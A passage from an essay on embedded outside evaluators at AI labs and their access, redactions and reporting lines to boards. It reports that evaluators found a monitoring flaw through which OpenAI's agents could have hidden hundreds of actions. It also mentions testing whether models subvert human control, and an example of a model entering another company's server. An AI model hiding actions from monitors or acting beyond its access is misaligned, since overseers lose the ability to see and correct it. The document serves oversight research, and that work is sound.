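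The record in banking is mixed. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. It also found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks. Regular contact with a supervisor evidently did not make up for the board's lack of information.

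California poses a further difficulty because the official who would hold these meetings is suing both the company and the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise directors to say as little as possible. An agency that supervises but doesn't prosecute would find it easier to get directors to talk.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, gives the main terms:

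- Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.
- Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories.
- METR can publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

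These terms are good by industry standards, but their exclusion of privileged information has received too little attention. Lawyers often run the investigation after a serious incident, and much of what they write is then privileged. The Post Office treated the Swift Review as privileged, so an evaluator working there under Anthropic's terms might never have seen it. METR could still read the engineers' logs, which is much better than seeing neither the logs nor the lawyers' reports.

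Excluding architecture is easier to justify, because it is the secret a competitor would most like to have. But a model's design can also determine whether humans can read its reasoning, which was the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator who can't see the design would have to infer from the model's behaviour what an engineer could quickly tell her.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier lab and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic selected METR and could presumably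 decline to renew the agreement.

For its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was arguably true but left out the uncertainty, which METR could point out because it had read both versions. It is unclear which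 version Anthropic's directors read.

But outsiders often can't check an evaluator's conclusions. On November 5 METR published a separate assessment, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. It also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other labs how to go faster.

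Some reports are redacted less heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report itself noted.

### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI began with a pilot from July 21 to August 11, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test the system that monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site, and their company-issued devices stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI's own staff had not recognised the danger, or at least had not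 fixed it, which is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find problems that insiders miss. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on October 22, which was 72 days after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not disclose the redacted information on their own. They said they expected more transparency in the future.

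In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Covers one run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
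| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so none is likely to ask whether a warning reached the board.

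If Apollo's team is approached by someone OpenAI hasn't approved, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. A tester who thinks her manager is burying a finding therefore can't take it to the assessors in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, the group that investigated the German wiki, told NPR that the assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

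Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent inquiry would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support the criticism. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That defence is fair for a pilot but would be poor if the terms look the same in a year.

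### Can an evaluator go to the board?

Press accounts of these agreements mention no right for an evaluator to take a finding directly to the directors or a regulator, though the contracts may contain one. According to CNA, METR proposed in October that labs allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Those proposals would help the public more than the board.

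Publication can inform directors indirectly, but it is slow, and they see only the redacted version unless an executive passes on the original. OpenAI's SSC may have received all 61 pages of the pilot report or only the public summary. California's SB 53 gives outside evaluators little protection, because its worker protections cover a developer's own employees.

A lab could fix this with two sentences in the contract. The first would let the evaluator send any finding, unredacted, to the chair of the board's safety committee. The second would let the evaluator give the same text to a named regulator in confidence if the committee doesn't respond within a set time. The directors already owe the company a duty of confidence, so the first sentence poses little risk to it. Labs will resist the second because a regulator can use what it receives against them, but that sentence would give the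 committee a strong reason to respond.

### Leaks and frank writing

Sharing information with more people raises the risk of leaks, and AI labs have secrets to protect. The Straits Times reports that companies worry about evaluators taking what they learn to competitors. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

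An additional reader adds more to the risk of a leak when fewer people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 employees know, six more readers raise the chance of a leak by less than one percentage point, from about 87 percent. If only ten people know, the same six raise it from about 10 percent to 15 percent. The risk of leaks is therefore a serious objection to sharing a closely held model design, but a very weak one to sharing an incident that half the security team has already discussed.

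Labs can also give outside evaluators different levels of access, as Anthropic does. Its lowest tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access. A board committee could use the same approach. Every member could learn the facts of an incident, for example that the model entered another company's server, which gives nothing away to a competitor. Perhaps one technically expert director could also see the model's design.

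Tiering does less to encourage frank writing. An engineer who expects directors, evaluators and eventually a court to read her notes may write "unexpected network activity" from the start, and then nobody can recover what she really thought from the logs or an audit. Restricting the notes to a few readers doesn't solve this, because a subpoena reaches every tier. Spoken briefings don't solve it either. At the Post Office, they left directors and lawyers disagreeing years later about what anyone had said. A lab can ask engineers to record what they saw and leave the legal labels to others, and it can keep the automatic logs, which don't depend on anyone's courage. It can also avoid punishing people for candour, because the fear that Tomek Korbak described among his former OpenAI colleagues, in the Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, will probably soften more reports than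 a wider circulation list would.
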